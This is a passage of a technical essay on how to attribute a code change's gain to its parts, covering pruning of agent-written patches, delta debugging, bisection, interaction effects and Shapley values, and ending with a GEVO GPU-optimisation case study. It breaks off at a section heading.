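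Goel and colleagues then defined a stronger oracle, which counts a block as needed if the tests fail without it or if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. The mean share of needed blocks rose from 0.864 to 0.970 for developers and from 0.887 to 0.925 for agents. The agents' share had been 2.3 percentage points higher than the developers' and was now 4.5 points lower.

This reversal is weaker evidence against agents than it looks, because the rule for counting a block as needed favours developers. A developer's block that changes behaviour always counts, since the change matches the developer's own patch by definition, while an agent's block counts only if the agent made the same choice as the developer. A more even-handed rule counts any block that changes behaviour, and under it agents scored slightly higher than developers (0.978 against 0.970). But that rule also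 credits agents for behaviour nobody requested. Whether agents write more unneeded code than people therefore depends on which rule is used.

### Pruning by self-audit and by tests

Goel and colleagues tried two substitutes for a task's own tests when removing unneeded blocks from SWE-bench Verified patches. They needed substitutes because the task's tests are hidden from the agent in a benchmark and often don't exist in ordinary work.

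In the self-audit, a model receives the issue and its own final diff and must justify every hunk. Any hunk it can't justify is removed. For a few of the models, a closely related model did the audit instead. Test-based pruning reverts one block at a time, keeps the reversion if the available tests still pass, and continues from the reduced patch. The researchers ran this pruning once with only the agent's own tests and once with the repository's existing tests as well. In the results below, precision is the proportion of removed blocks that the stronger oracle also classifies as unneeded, and recall is the proportion of all unneeded blocks that the method removed.

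| | Self-audit | Agent's tests | Agent's and repository's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 6,345 | 2,495 | 2,495 |
| Code blocks removed | 1,238 of 13,729 | 997 of 5,060 | 863 of 5,060 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 39.6% | 46.3% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches still passing | 98.2% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

The self-audit finds about a third of the unneeded code and rarely breaks a patch. Test-based pruning finds about two thirds, but more than half of the code it removes is needed. Most of its mistakes are blocks whose behaviour is not exercised by the agent's tests or the repository's tests. When the researchers planted small bugs in a sample of the patches, the tests that agents had added caught 68% of them, while the hidden task tests caught 77%.

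The columns aren't strictly comparable, because test-based pruning was possible only where the log contained a usable test command that passed repeatedly. The 89.1% also makes the result look better than it is, because the procedure never removes a patch's only code block, and 1,468 of the 2,495 patches had just one. The failures must all have come from the other 1,027 patches, about a quarter of which failed.

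Removing only the blocks that both methods reject is safe but doesn't achieve much. On 2,344 patches, it kept 98.3% passing with a precision of 67.7%, hardly better than the self-audit alone, and recall fell to 27.1%. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests first pass helps even less. In 3,031 runs where the agent had kept editing, going back to that point reduced the number of code blocks only from 7,419 to 7,269. Test-based pruning is best used to give a reviewer a list of blocks to inspect. If nobody will check the result, the self-audit is the better choice.

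The same data suggest that redundant blocks rarely mislead a one-at-a-time test. Across 6,724 patches, the stronger oracle classified 2,717 code blocks as unneeded when each was reverted alone. When the researchers removed all of these blocks from each patch at once, 6,710 of the patches still passed. Many more should have failed if redundancy were common. However, more than half of these patches had only one code block, so redundancy may well be more common in the larger changes that agents submit.

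### From passing tests to the size of a gain

Delta Residue Attribution attributes passing tests, but not the size of a gain, to blocks of code. Its oracle returns only pass or fail, so the method classifies a block as unneeded if it makes a program twice as fast without affecting any test. It also counts two needed blocks equally, however much each contributes.

Setting a pass mark on the score wouldn't solve this. In the constructed example, suppose a version passes if it scores at least 70. Removing A, B or C leaves 69, 66 or 68, so all three are needed and the necessity share is 3/4. With a pass mark of 68, only B is needed and the share is 1/4. Neither result shows that removing A, B or C lowers the score by 3, 6 or 4 points.

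The replay and the tracing of blocks to steps could stay as they are, but measuring a gain would require changes to the grading:

- Record the score itself. For each part the result would be f(P) − f(P without x), with its sign, so that parts that lower the score also show up.
- Measure more than one task. Goel and colleagues rerun the tests of the single issue that a patch fixes. A change to a program that answers questions needs the whole benchmark for every part removed, and repeated runs if the score varies between them.
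- Leave broken versions out, since they have no score, instead of counting the missing part as needed.
- Group the blocks by purpose where one idea spans several of them.
- Measure each part alone on the baseline as well. Goel and colleagues only ever start from the finished patch, which suits a reviewer deciding what to delete but not a developer who wants to reuse one part elsewhere.

Their behavioural scripts would still be useful after these changes. D, the refactor in the constructed example, has a leave-one-out value of 0, and a reviewer might accept it as harmless tidying. Running the program with and without D on inputs outside the benchmark would test whether D changes the program's behaviour.

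## Delta debugging applied to a gain

Testing one part at a time takes few measurements, but it doesn't show which parts together would be enough to produce the gain. Delta debugging looks for such a set. Programmers normally use it when a program stops working after a large set of edits and they want to know which edits caused the failure. They can use the same method to look for the parts that produced a gain.

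*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a failure in a graphical front end that Zeller maintained for the GNU debugger, GDB. When GDB moved from version 4.16 to 4.17, the front end stopped passing arguments to the program being debugged. The two versions differed in 178,000 lines, and Zeller had no commit history to search. His tool divided the lines into 8,721 separate edits. Each rebuild took about six minutes, so testing every edit alone would have taken 37 days.

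The tool instead tested large groups of edits and then divided whichever group still caused the failure. When it grouped the edits at random, the search took 470 tests and 48 hours. Most of the first 457 tests gave no usable result, because an arbitrary mixture of old and new code rarely makes a working program. In a second run, the tool kept together edits that were in the same directory or file or had identifiers in common, and the search took 289 tests and 20 hours. Both runs ended at the same line, where the edit would probably have looked like harmless tidying to someone reading the diff. It changed the start of a message from "Arguments" to "Argument list", which the front end couldn't parse.

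### What the search assumes

Zeller defines three properties that make a quick search possible. They are stated here for any effect, whether a crash or a higher score:

- Monotony. If a set of parts produces the effect, adding more parts doesn't remove it.
- Unambiguity. The effect has one cause. If two sets both produce it, the parts they share also produce it.
- Consistency. Every combination of parts gives a definite result.

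His basic algorithm splits the parts into two halves and tests each. If one half produces the effect, the search continues inside that half. If neither does, the effect must need parts from both, so it searches each half while keeping the other half applied. The algorithm finds a single responsible part in a logarithmic number of tests, and a combination of parts in fewer than two tests per part. When all three properties hold, the result is minimal, meaning no smaller selection from it produces the effect.

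Software often violates these properties. Combinations that don't build violate consistency, and an extended version of the algorithm handles them by trying smaller groups. If the effect has several independent causes, the search finds one of them. If monotony or unambiguity doesn't hold, the search may return a combination with more parts than necessary.

### The ddmin algorithm

Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, introduced an algorithm, ddmin, that guarantees less but needs none of the three properties. It always returns a 1-minimal set, one from which no single part can go without losing the effect. They used it to shorten inputs that crash a program, but it works on any list of parts. In the pseudocode below, a set "passes" if the program with those parts shows the effect:

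```
ddmin(P):                        # P passes, the empty set does not
    S = P
    n = 2
    while S has more than one part:
        split S into n groups of about equal size
        if some group G passes:
            S = G
            n = 2
        else if S without some group G passes:
            S = S without G
            n = max(n - 1, 2)
        else if n < number of parts in S:
            n = min(2n, number of parts in S)
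        else:
            return S
    return S
```

The algorithm first tries a large reduction, keeping one group and dropping everything else. If no single group is enough, it tries dropping one group at a time. If that fails too, it doubles the number of groups and tries again. It stops when every group is a single part and no single part can be dropped, so the remaining set is 1-minimal.

In the best case, one part produces the effect in every combination that contains it. Each round then halves the set in at most two tests, so p parts take at most 2 log₂ p tests. In the worst case, no test passes until every group is a single part, which takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2p = 4p tests. The search then removes one part per round, always on the last attempt, which takes another p² − p tests, for a total of p² + 3p. For a patch with 21 hunks, which has more than two million versions, the limits are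 8 and 504 tests.

Actual searches can fall anywhere between these limits. Zeller and Hildebrandt reduced an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to one line in 57 tests. They also reduced a random input that crashed the Unix tool flex from a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, but the search then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. When every test is a full benchmark run, a reviewer may reasonably stop before the set is 1-minimal.

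### From a failure to a gain

A crash either happens or doesn't, but a gain has a size, so the reviewer has to decide how much of it a reduced change must keep. That share is the retention threshold, t. A subset S passes if

f(S) ≥ f(∅) + t × (f(P) − f(∅)).

The right-hand side is the pass mark. A version that doesn't build or run is unresolved, and ddmin won't reduce to it or to a version that scores too low. The reviewer should still record unresolved versions separately from low-scoring ones, since a part may end up in the final set only because the program can't run without it.

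In the constructed example, a threshold of two thirds gives a pass mark of 60 + 8 = 68. The parts are in the order A, B, C, D, so the first group is A + B, which scores 68 and passes. The algorithm drops C and D without testing them separately. It then tests A, which scores 60, and B, which scores 68. It returns B alone after three tests.

With a pass mark of 71, which keeps eleven twelfths of the gain, the search takes much longer:

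1. Two groups. A + B scores 68 and C + D scores 61, so neither passes.
2. Four groups. A scores 60, B 68, C 61 and D 60, so none passes.
3. The full change without each part in turn. B + C + D scores 69, A + C + D 66 and A + B + D 68. A + B + C scores 72 and passes, so D goes.
4. The remaining set without each part in turn. B + C scores 69 and A + C scores 66. The search has already measured A + B at 68.

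The algorithm can't remove any more parts, so it returns A + B + C after 12 distinct tests. Testing every subset except the two whose scores the reviewer already had would take 14, so delta debugging saves only two tests on a change this small if the threshold is high. The count of 12 assumes that the program stores each result, since it would otherwise test several subsets twice.

Zeller's 1999 algorithm would return the same set after only five tests: A + B, C + D, A + C + D, B + C + D and A + B + C. It can skip the other tests because the scores in the example meet all three assumptions at this pass mark. A reviewer seldom knows in advance whether the scores do, but can check the result afterwards by removing each part in turn. That would add two tests here, A + C and B + C, for a total of seven.

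#### What the threshold decides

The scores are the same in every search, but the choice of threshold changes the result:

| Share of the gain to keep | Pass mark | Set that ddmin returns | Distinct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 66 | B | 3 |
| 2/3 | 68 | B | 3 |
| 3/4 | 69 | B + C | 9 |
| 11/12 | 71 | A + B + C | 12 |

A reviewer who used a threshold of two thirds could report that the majority vote explains the gain and the new algorithm is unnecessary, while one who used eleven twelfths could report that the new algorithm is essential. Each conclusion is correct for its threshold but would mislead readers who weren't told what the threshold was. Choosing the threshold before the search and reporting it with the result at least prevents reviewers from picking whichever number gives the answer they prefer.

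Crash tests show a similar effect. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, a draft of the 2002 paper, compares two tests for shortened inputs. One accepts any crash, while the other also requires the program to crash at the same place as before. For one input to the typesetting program troff, the loose test left 3 characters and the strict one left 393. The strict test leaves more because more of the original input is needed to pass it.

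The search can drop a part that contributes to the gain. At a threshold of three quarters, ddmin drops A, although adding A to B + C raises the score by three points. The problem grows when many parts each contribute a little. If twelve parts independently add one point each, a threshold of three quarters keeps nine of them, and only their position in the list determines which nine.

The result doesn't rank the remaining parts either, but the scores logged during the search help to compare them. In the search with a pass mark of 71, step 2 measured each part alone and step 3 measured the full change with each part removed. Add-one-in and leave-one-out use these same measurements, so it makes sense to save every score, not only whether it passed. Saved scores also reduce the number of new tests needed to try another pass mark. After the search at 71, the search at 69 needs only one new test,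 of B + D.

#### When two different sets are enough

In the constructed example, two sets pass at a pass mark of 66. B scores 68 alone, and A + C scores 66. The sets have no part in common, so the scores violate unambiguity, and the order of the list determines which set ddmin finds. In the order A, B, C, D, it returns B. In the order A, C, B, D, the first group is A + C, which passes, and ddmin returns it because neither A nor C passes alone.

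Zeller and Hildebrandt used delta debugging to find the cause of something they wanted instead of a failure. A program crashed the GCC compiler, but switching on 31 optimisation options together prevented the crash, and they wanted to know which options were responsible. Seven tests led to `-ffast-math`, which was a poor workaround because it can change a program's results. They removed it from the list and searched again. Another seven tests led to `-fforce-addr`, which also prevents the crash on its own. With both removed, the remaining 29 options did not prevent the crash, so they stopped.

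The same procedure works for a gain. After ddmin returns B at a pass mark of 66, the reviewer removes B from the full change and measures the remaining parts, A + C + D. They score 66, so a second search is worthwhile, and it returns A + C. At a pass mark of 68, A + C + D fails, so if the scores are monotone, every passing set must contain B.

With both sets, the reviewer can choose between them. B is one part but calls the model five times per question, while A + C is two parts and calls it once, with longer outputs. In *Generalizing and Criticizing Delta Debugging*, Regehr points out that ddmin is a greedy search that uses size as its measure of quality, and that other measures can replace size. For example, his group has also reduced test programs to minimise the number of instructions they execute. A reviewer could likewise choose the passing set with the fewest model calls, the shortest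 running time or the fewest lines of code.

### When adding a part lowers the score

In the constructed example, adding a part to a set never lowers the score. With real changes it can, as in Zhou and colleagues' robot navigation work, where adding only the history tags lowered the baseline's score. When scores can fall this way, ddmin may stop at a set that is 1-minimal but much larger than necessary.

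Another invented change has four parts, W, X, Y and Z. The baseline scores 60, the full change scores 70 and the pass mark is 68. W and Y add ten points when both are present and nothing otherwise. X writes intermediate results in a new format and Z reads that format. Including both X and Z leaves the score unchanged, but including only one of them lowers it by 20 points.

The search begins with W + X and Y + Z, which both score 40. On their own, W and Y each score 60, and X and Z each score 40. Removing W or Y from the full change gives 60. Removing X or Z gives 50, because the other of the two is still there. All ten tests fall short of 68, so ddmin returns the entire change without ever testing W + Y, which scores 70.

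The output is correct by the definition of 1-minimal, since no single part can go. A reader could still conclude that the file format contributes to the gain. Three things would help:

- Change the order. With the list W, Y, X, Z, the first group passes immediately and the search returns W + Y after three tests. Zeller's grouping of related edits in GDB improves the chances of this.
- Remove pairs. Zeller and Hildebrandt define an n-minimal set as one from which no combination of up to n parts can go. Checking every pair takes p(p − 1)/2 further tests, which is 6 for this change and 190 for one with twenty parts.
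- Search differently. Regehr suggests backtracking or simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse step. His group found that running four different reduction programs one after another often got past a point where one was stuck.

Even these don't guarantee the smallest passing set. Misherghi and Su (2006), in *HDD*, proved that deciding whether a failure-producing input of a given size exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Noise can also push a score near the pass mark to the wrong side of it and send the search in the wrong direction.

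### Faster variants

#### Searching a hierarchy

The ddmin algorithm treats its parts as a flat list, although programs and many of their inputs are structured as trees. Misherghi and Su run ddmin on one level of the tree at a time. For a C program that crashes a compiler, their algorithm first finds which functions and global declarations are necessary and deletes the rest. It then does the same for the statements inside the remaining functions, and so on down to parts of expressions. Deleting a function early avoids the tests its contents would have needed, and every version has valid syntax.

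On four programs that crashed GCC, ddmin needed 8 to 26 times as many tests as the hierarchical search. For the program with the largest difference, the hierarchical search took 144 tests instead of 3,727 and left 57 tokens instead of 102. But its result isn't always 1-minimal, because the algorithm doesn't return to a higher level after deleting something lower down. In this program, it deleted part of a long expression but left the declarations of variables that were no longer used. Repeating the whole search until it could delete nothing more took 304 tests in total and left 19 tokens.

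For a change to a program, the levels could be files, hunks and lines. *Iterative Delta Debugging* (Artho) takes them directly from a standard diff. If a file's edits aren't needed, the search drops them all at once; otherwise it looks at the hunks and then at the lines. This works best when edits depend only on others nearby. If an edit changes a function's signature, every call to that function has to change too, but a hierarchy of files puts calls in different files into separate groups.

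#### Learning from earlier tests

Other variants use the results so far to choose the next test. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) describes two. CHISEL uses reinforcement learning to predict which versions are most likely to pass, and tests those first. ProbDD, the method that went wrong on compile errors in Song and colleagues' example, estimates each element's chance of success and uses those estimates to build its tests.

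Tao and Xue's own method skips tests instead. If a set fails and the search space is monotone, every subset of it must also fail, so testing those subsets is a waste. Since real programs are only partly monotone, the method estimates how far it can rely on this rule:

1. After each test, compare the result with earlier ones and update a running total, which is the number of results that fit monotony minus the number that violate it.
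2. Convert the total into a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Before a test that monotony would make redundant, skip it with a probability equal to the confidence.

Adding the method to CHISEL, which reduces programs while preserving a failure, cut processing time by 59.2% and made the final programs 6.7% smaller than with CHISEL alone. Compared with ProbDD, the method took 22.0% less time and left programs 3.0% smaller.

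These figures come from reducing programs that trigger failures, where a set either passes or doesn't. The constructed example suggests how many tests the idea could save when searching for the source of a gain. At a pass mark of 71, A + B and C + D both fall short, so under full monotony no single part can pass, and the search could skip all four single parts. It could also skip B + C and A + C, because B + C + D and A + C + D have already failed. That would leave six of the 12 tests. But the reviewer would lose the scores of the parts alone, which are useful for other purposes. With the parts W to Z, the same rule would also exclude W + Y, the best answer, because W + X + Y had failed.

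### Delta debugging of prompts

Agents that edit programs built on language models often rewrite the prompts too. A prompt can be split into sentences, but a long prompt has many, and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Delta Debugging for LLM-integrated Systems* (Zhu, Mansur and colleagues, 2026) adapts delta debugging to this setting to find the sentences responsible for wrong answers.

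The method shortens the list of passages before the search starts. It wraps every sentence or paragraph in a unique marker and prompts the model to cite the markers of the passages it uses in its reasoning. It drops any passage that the model doesn't cite, then tests subsets of the rest by repeated halving.

In the paper's running example, a model answers questions about Amazon's cloud documentation. It wrongly states that a customer must create a function from the same account as the container registry, and it cites five passages. The answer is wrong with all five passages and still wrong with three of them. It is correct with two of those three, but wrong with only the remaining one, which is an outdated sentence in the documentation.

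Zhu and colleagues report that models cited the markers reliably and that the search isolated problem passages on two benchmarks, one for prompts under development and one for prompts in production. The approach relies on these citations, but a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. When the search is for the source of a gain, a prompt sentence could improve the score without appearing in the reasoning. The reviewer should therefore first measure the prompt with only the cited passages, and start the search only if that shortened prompt still reaches the pass mark.

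The search also requires a way to tell which answers are wrong. Where no reference answer exists, Zhu and colleagues run the same query at least ten times and treat the most common answer as correct. This can find passages that make a model inconsistent, but it misses errors that the model makes nearly every time, which an outdated sentence may well cause. A benchmark gain doesn't have this problem if the benchmark has reference answers, since the score already depends on them.

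### Bisection over a commit history

When the parts of a change are commits in a known order, bisection can find the first commit with the effect in far fewer tests. It tests the version halfway through the history, then repeats the search in the earlier half if that version shows the effect and in the later half if it doesn't. The version control program git has this built in. With p commits, bisection takes about log₂ p tests, and it considers only the p + 1 versions that existed in the history instead of all 2^p combinations.

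Zeller compared ordered and unordered searches on a crash in his own front end. Its developers had made 116 logical changes between two releases, and his tool divided these changes into 344 edits. With the edits in random order, delta debugging took 31 tests. When the tool used the edits' dates and tested each edit only together with all earlier ones, the search became almost a pure bisection and took 12 tests. Nearly all these versions were testable because each was close to a version that had existed during development.

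For a gain, bisection finds the commit at which the score first reaches the pass mark. This can be very different from the parts that produced the gain. Suppose the agent in the constructed example had committed its parts separately, and the pass mark is 71:

- In the order A, B, C, D the scores are 60, 68, 72 and 72, so bisection identifies C.
- In the order B, C, A, D they are 68, 69, 72 and 72, so it identifies A.
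- In the order C, A, B, D they are 61, 66, 72 and 72, so it identifies B.

The finished program is identical each time, and A, B and C are all necessary to reach 71, but bisection identifies only whichever of them came last. A variant of delta debugging by Zeller and Hildebrandt has a similar limitation. It looks for two versions that differ in a single part, where only one version shows the effect. This is usually faster than ddmin, but as Misherghi and Su object, the part isn't responsible on its own, and the programmer still has to find out what else matters.

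Bisection also assumes that once the score passes the threshold, it stays above it. The score of Robeyns and colleagues' self-editing agent dipped to 27% in round 13 and recovered a round later. If a bisection for the first version above 40% tests round 13, it will search only later rounds and could return round 14, even though an earlier version had already scored above 40%. Measuring every version avoids this error and is practical when the history is short.

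Many agents submit their work as one commit, so there are no intermediate versions to bisect. When there is a history, bisection and delta debugging work well together. Artho describes finding two successive versions with different results, then using delta debugging to reduce the difference between them. His own method covers histories in which the test won't run on older versions, perhaps because they lack a feature it needs. It goes back one version at a time. Whenever the result changes without the test passing, it uses delta debugging to find a small patch that restores the previous result, then applies that patch to older versions as it continues. A reviewer could do the same when a benchmark depends on an interface that the agent added halfway through its work, but every older version the reviewer measures would then include the patch.

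## Interactions between parts and how to divide the credit

In the constructed example, the new search algorithm (A) adds nothing to the baseline and the longer output (C) adds one point, but together they add six. The other five points come from an interaction, because they appear only when both parts are present. For any two parts i and j,

interaction(i, j) = f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅).

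The interaction between A and C is 66 − 60 − 61 + 60 = 5. Between A and B it is 68 − 60 − 68 + 60 = 0, and between B and C it is also 0.

A positive interaction is a synergy, and a negative one usually means that the parts are redundant. The two parsing fixes discussed earlier each raised the score from 60 to 65, and both together also gave 65. Their interaction is 65 − 65 − 65 + 60 = −5, because whichever fix comes second adds five points less than it would alone. A pair of parts can also have a positive interaction without improving the score. Each of the file-format edits X and Z from the previous section lowers the score by 20 points when applied without the other, but applying both leaves it unchanged, so their interaction is +40.

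The interaction between two parts can also depend on a third. With the majority vote (B) already in place, the interaction between A and C is 72 − 68 − 69 + 68 = 3 instead of 5. The difference of −2 is a three-way interaction. It could arise if the vote already corrects some of the answers that A and C would have corrected. Adding up every effect gives the whole gain:

0 (A) + 8 (B) + 1 (C) + 5 (A with C) − 2 (A, B and C together) = 12.

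Whether parts interact can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose two edits each halve a running time of 100 seconds, and together they reduce it to 25. If the saving is measured in seconds, the edits are partly redundant, since each saves 50 alone but they save only 75 together. They don't interact if the saving is measured as a ratio, because each edit halves the running time with or without the other. A reviewer should choose the unit before looking for interactions.

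### Measuring every combination

A full factorial design measures every subset of the parts, so the constructed example needs sixteen versions. Their scores are enough to calculate every interaction and each part's main effect, which is the mean score of the versions with the part minus the mean score of those without it. The main effects are 2 points for A, 7.5 for B, 3 for C and 0 for D, the refactor.

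The number of versions doubles with each extra part, so experimenters often use a fractional design, which measures a balanced selection of the subsets. One such design for four parts takes only the eight versions with an even number of parts:

| Parts applied | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| A + B | 68 |
| A + C | 66 |
| A + D | 60 |
| B + C | 69 |
| B + D | 68 |
| C + D | 61 |
| A + B + C + D | 72 |

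These eight scores give the correct main effects for A, B and C, but they also make D appear to lower the score by half a point. D is present in exactly those versions that contain an odd number of the other three parts, so no analysis of these scores can separate D's effect from the three-way interaction of A, B and C.

Pairs of parts have the same problem. The versions with both or neither of A and C average 66.5, and the others average 64.5, which suggests that A and C work well together. But the same four versions have both or neither of B and D, so B and D could equally be the pair that works well together. The reviewer could settle the question by testing A alone and C alone. Together with the table's scores for no parts and for A + C, these two scores give the interaction between A and C directly as 5.

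Smaller fractions can distort the main effects too. If a reviewer leaves out D and measures only A, B, C and A + B + C, the main effect of B appears to be 9.5 points. The other four versions of the three parts give 5.5, and all eight give 7.5. Fractional designs work well when interactions are small compared with the main effects, which is a risky assumption when an agent wrote the parts to work together.

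### The Shapley value

In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a group whose members earn more together than apart. The same rule can divide a gain among the parts of a change. It considers every order in which someone could add the parts, notes how much the score rises when each part arrives, and averages these amounts. For p parts, the Shapley value of part x is

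φ(x) = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ f(S with x) − f(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain x, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before x.

D never changes the score, so six orders of A, B and C are enough for the constructed example:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
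| A, B, C | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Mean | 1.83 | 7.33 | 2.83 |

Including 0 for D, the values sum to the 12-point gain. Dividing each interaction in the list of effects above equally among its parts gives the same values. For example, A gets half of the five points it produces with C, minus a third of the two points lost when all three parts are present, so its value is 2.5 − 0.67 = 1.83.

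Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency. The shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry. Two parts that add the same amount to every set of other parts get equal shares.
- Null part. A part that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity. If the score is the sum of two scores, such as the points on two halves of a benchmark, each part's share is the sum of its shares on the two halves.

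With only two parts, a part's Shapley value is the average of its leave-one-out and add-one-in values. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) uses this version to study why models write worse code after their internal knowledge is edited. It divides the drop in performance between code that no longer compiles and code that compiles but gives wrong results. These two causes interact because a program has to compile before it can be correct. In one set of results for the editing method FT-L, performance fell by 0.37 on problems that used the same programming interface as the edited example. Loss of compilable code accounted for 0.22 of the drop and incorrect results for 0.14, with the remainder due to rounding. On problems with other interfaces, performance fell by 0.12, all of it from incorrect results.

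### Whether any division is right

When parts interact, there may be no fact about how much of the gain each one produced. The five points from A and C appear only when both are present, so no measurement can show how many belong to A. The Shapley value gives half to each because of its symmetry property. Someone could reasonably object that A deserves more because it is the idea and C only changes a constant, or that C deserves more because A was useless until C allowed it to work.

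Other ways of measuring the parts give other figures:

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 3 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Main effect in a full factorial design | 2 | 7.5 | 3 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.83 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 0 | 12 |

All four put C ahead of A, but path ablation, which credited A with 3 points and C with 1, reverses them.

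Shapley values also depend on how the reviewer divides the change into parts, so they are meaningful only together with the list of parts. If the reviewer treats A and C as one part, its value is 5, whereas their separate values add up to 4.67. B's value falls from 7.33 to 7, although neither B nor the program has changed.

One reply to the objection is that nobody has to divide the five points. A reviewer can report that B adds 8 points, C adds 1, A and C add a further 5 as a pair, and the interaction among all three subtracts 2. This accounts for the whole gain, and a developer who wants to reuse A can see that they should take C as well. However, the report can get long, because a change with ten parts can have 45 pairwise interactions and many more among larger groups.

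A reviewer can also choose the measure that fits the decision, as when choosing between leave-one-out and add-one-in. A's Shapley value of 1.83 points does not predict the effect of deleting A or adding it alone, because no single step changes the result by that amount. The Shapley value is most useful for splitting a fixed total, for example to pay several contributors or to decide which parts of a program deserve more development time. Code reviewers seldom have to do this, so it would usually be better to report the leave-one-out and add-one-in values, along with any large interactions.

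### A detailed precedent: GPU code evolved by GEVO

The most detailed example of such an analysis predates large changes written by language models. *GEVO* (Liou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a program of the same name that uses evolutionary search to speed up code for graphics processors (GPUs). It works on the compiler's intermediate representation, a low-level form of the program between source code and machine instructions. GEVO copies, deletes, moves, replaces or swaps instructions at random, repairs the data dependencies that this breaks, and keeps fast versions that pass the tests. Each version carries a list of the edits that produced it. To combine two versions, GEVO pools their lists, shuffles the edits and splits them into two new lists.

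Liou, Awan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization*, ran GEVO on ADEPT, a program that aligns DNA and protein sequences. They used both the original version and one that an expert had made 20 to 30 times faster by hand. The search on the hand-tuned version took seven days and about 300 generations of 256 variants each. A variant had to align 30,000 pairs of DNA sequences without error, and the researchers checked the final program on another 4.6 million pairs. On an Nvidia P100 GPU, the final program was 28.9% faster than the hand-tuned code.

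The final program contained 1,394 edits, although the original had only about 1,700 instructions. Each edit was already a separate item on a list, so the researchers didn't have to divide the change into parts. They used two algorithms and an exhaustive search to find the edits that mattered.

#### Removing weak edits

The first algorithm goes through the edits once:

1. Measure the program with and without the next edit, leaving out any edits already discarded.
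2. If the edit improves performance by less than 1%, discard it permanently.
3. Continue until every edit has had its turn.

This pass left 17 edits, and the speedup fell only from 28.9% to 28%. The algorithm measures each edit with the remaining ones in place, so it can keep an edit that does nothing alone but enables another. If two edits are redundant, it can remove one and keep the other, because it measures again after each removal. Unlike ddmin, it doesn't go back to check whether an edit it kept early has since become unnecessary.

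Discarding any one of these edits reduces performance by less than 1%, but hundreds of small losses can add up. Two years later, in *Evolving to Find Optimizations Humans Miss*, Liou, Awan and colleagues applied the method to oxDNA, a program that simulates DNA molecules. GEVO had made it 17.8% faster with 489 edits. A cutoff of 1% left eight edits and an improvement of 8%, so the discarded edits had produced more than half of the gain. With a cutoff of 0.5%, 101 edits remained and the improvement was 14.3%.

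Many of oxDNA's small edits served the same purpose. Of the 489, 268 changed functions in Nvidia's mathematics library, mostly sine and cosine. The compiler inserts a copy of such a function wherever the program calls it, so GEVO had to edit each copy separately. Most of these edits affected code that preserves accuracy for angles above 105,615 radians. The researchers found that oxDNA never passes such large angles to the sine function. When they disabled this code for sine directly in the library, oxDNA ran 4.7% faster. A single edit with that effect would have passed the 1% cutoff, but the gain was spread over dozens of edits that each looked negligible.

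#### Separating independent and interacting edits

For each of the 17 remaining edits, the second algorithm compares the percentage of running time saved by adding only that edit to the original program with the percentage saved by adding it last, after the other edits still under consideration. If the two percentages agree, it classifies the edit as independent and sets it aside. An edit stays in the interacting group if the program breaks when the edit is applied alone or when it is removed.

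This gave five independent edits, worth 7%, and twelve interacting ones, worth 17%. The two figures don't add up to 28%, possibly because they are reductions in running time. Cutting the running time by 7% and then by 17% removes about 23% of it, which makes a program about 30% faster.

Measuring an edit's effect in only two situations can miss an interaction. Suppose that in the constructed example A + B + C scored 69 instead of 72. A would add nothing to the baseline or to B + C, so the algorithm would classify it as independent, even though A would still add five points to C when B is absent. The interacting group also includes edits that the formula at the start of this section doesn't cover, because they crash or give wrong results on their own and so have no score.

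#### The four-edit cluster

To find out which of the twelve edits depended on each other, Liou and colleagues tested every subset, or 4,096 combinations. They found two separate clusters, and one of them produced 88.2% of the 17% improvement. Its four edits change how ADEPT's threads, the small tasks that a GPU runs in parallel, pass data to each other:

| Edit | What it does | Edits it needs | When GEVO found it |
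|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Makes every thread write its data to shared memory | None | First |
| 8 | Makes threads read one value from shared memory | 6 | Generation 47 |
| 10 | Makes threads read a second value from shared memory | 6 | Generation 213 |
| 5 | Changes which thread writes to an area of memory that is no longer needed | 6, 8 and 10 | Generation 221 |

The hand-tuned code had used private registers for most of these exchanges because they are much faster than shared memory. But one thread in a group often can't use them, and because the threads execute the same instructions in step, the rest have to wait whenever one takes the slower route. Liou and colleagues think this is why using only shared memory is faster. Edit 5 had the same effect on speed as deleting the code it changes, which is probably what a human would have done.

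A reviewer who tested these edits one at a time on the original program would have seen 5, 8 and 10 fail, and could have discarded three of the four edits behind most of the improvement. The dependencies between the edits also limit how credit can be divided. Only six of the sixteen subsets work, and only two of the 24 possible orders avoid a broken program: 6, 8, 10, 5 and 6, 10, 8, 5. A Shapley value over all the orders would need an invented score for every broken version. Averaging over only the two valid orders avoids this, but then edit 6 always comes first and edit 5 always comes last.

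The cluster also helps explain why repeated searches gave different results. In ten runs on the hand-tuned program, the final version was between 1.10 and 1.33 times as fast as the original. The least successful run found edits 6 and 10 but missed 8 and 5, while the most successful run extended the other cluster from two edits to four.

Liou and colleagues found no such interactions that mattered for performance in the original ADEPT, oxDNA or SIMCoV, a simulation of coronavirus infection in the lung. Removing one small block that repeatedly initialised the same memory made the original ADEPT more than thirty times faster.

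#### Edits that are hard to accept

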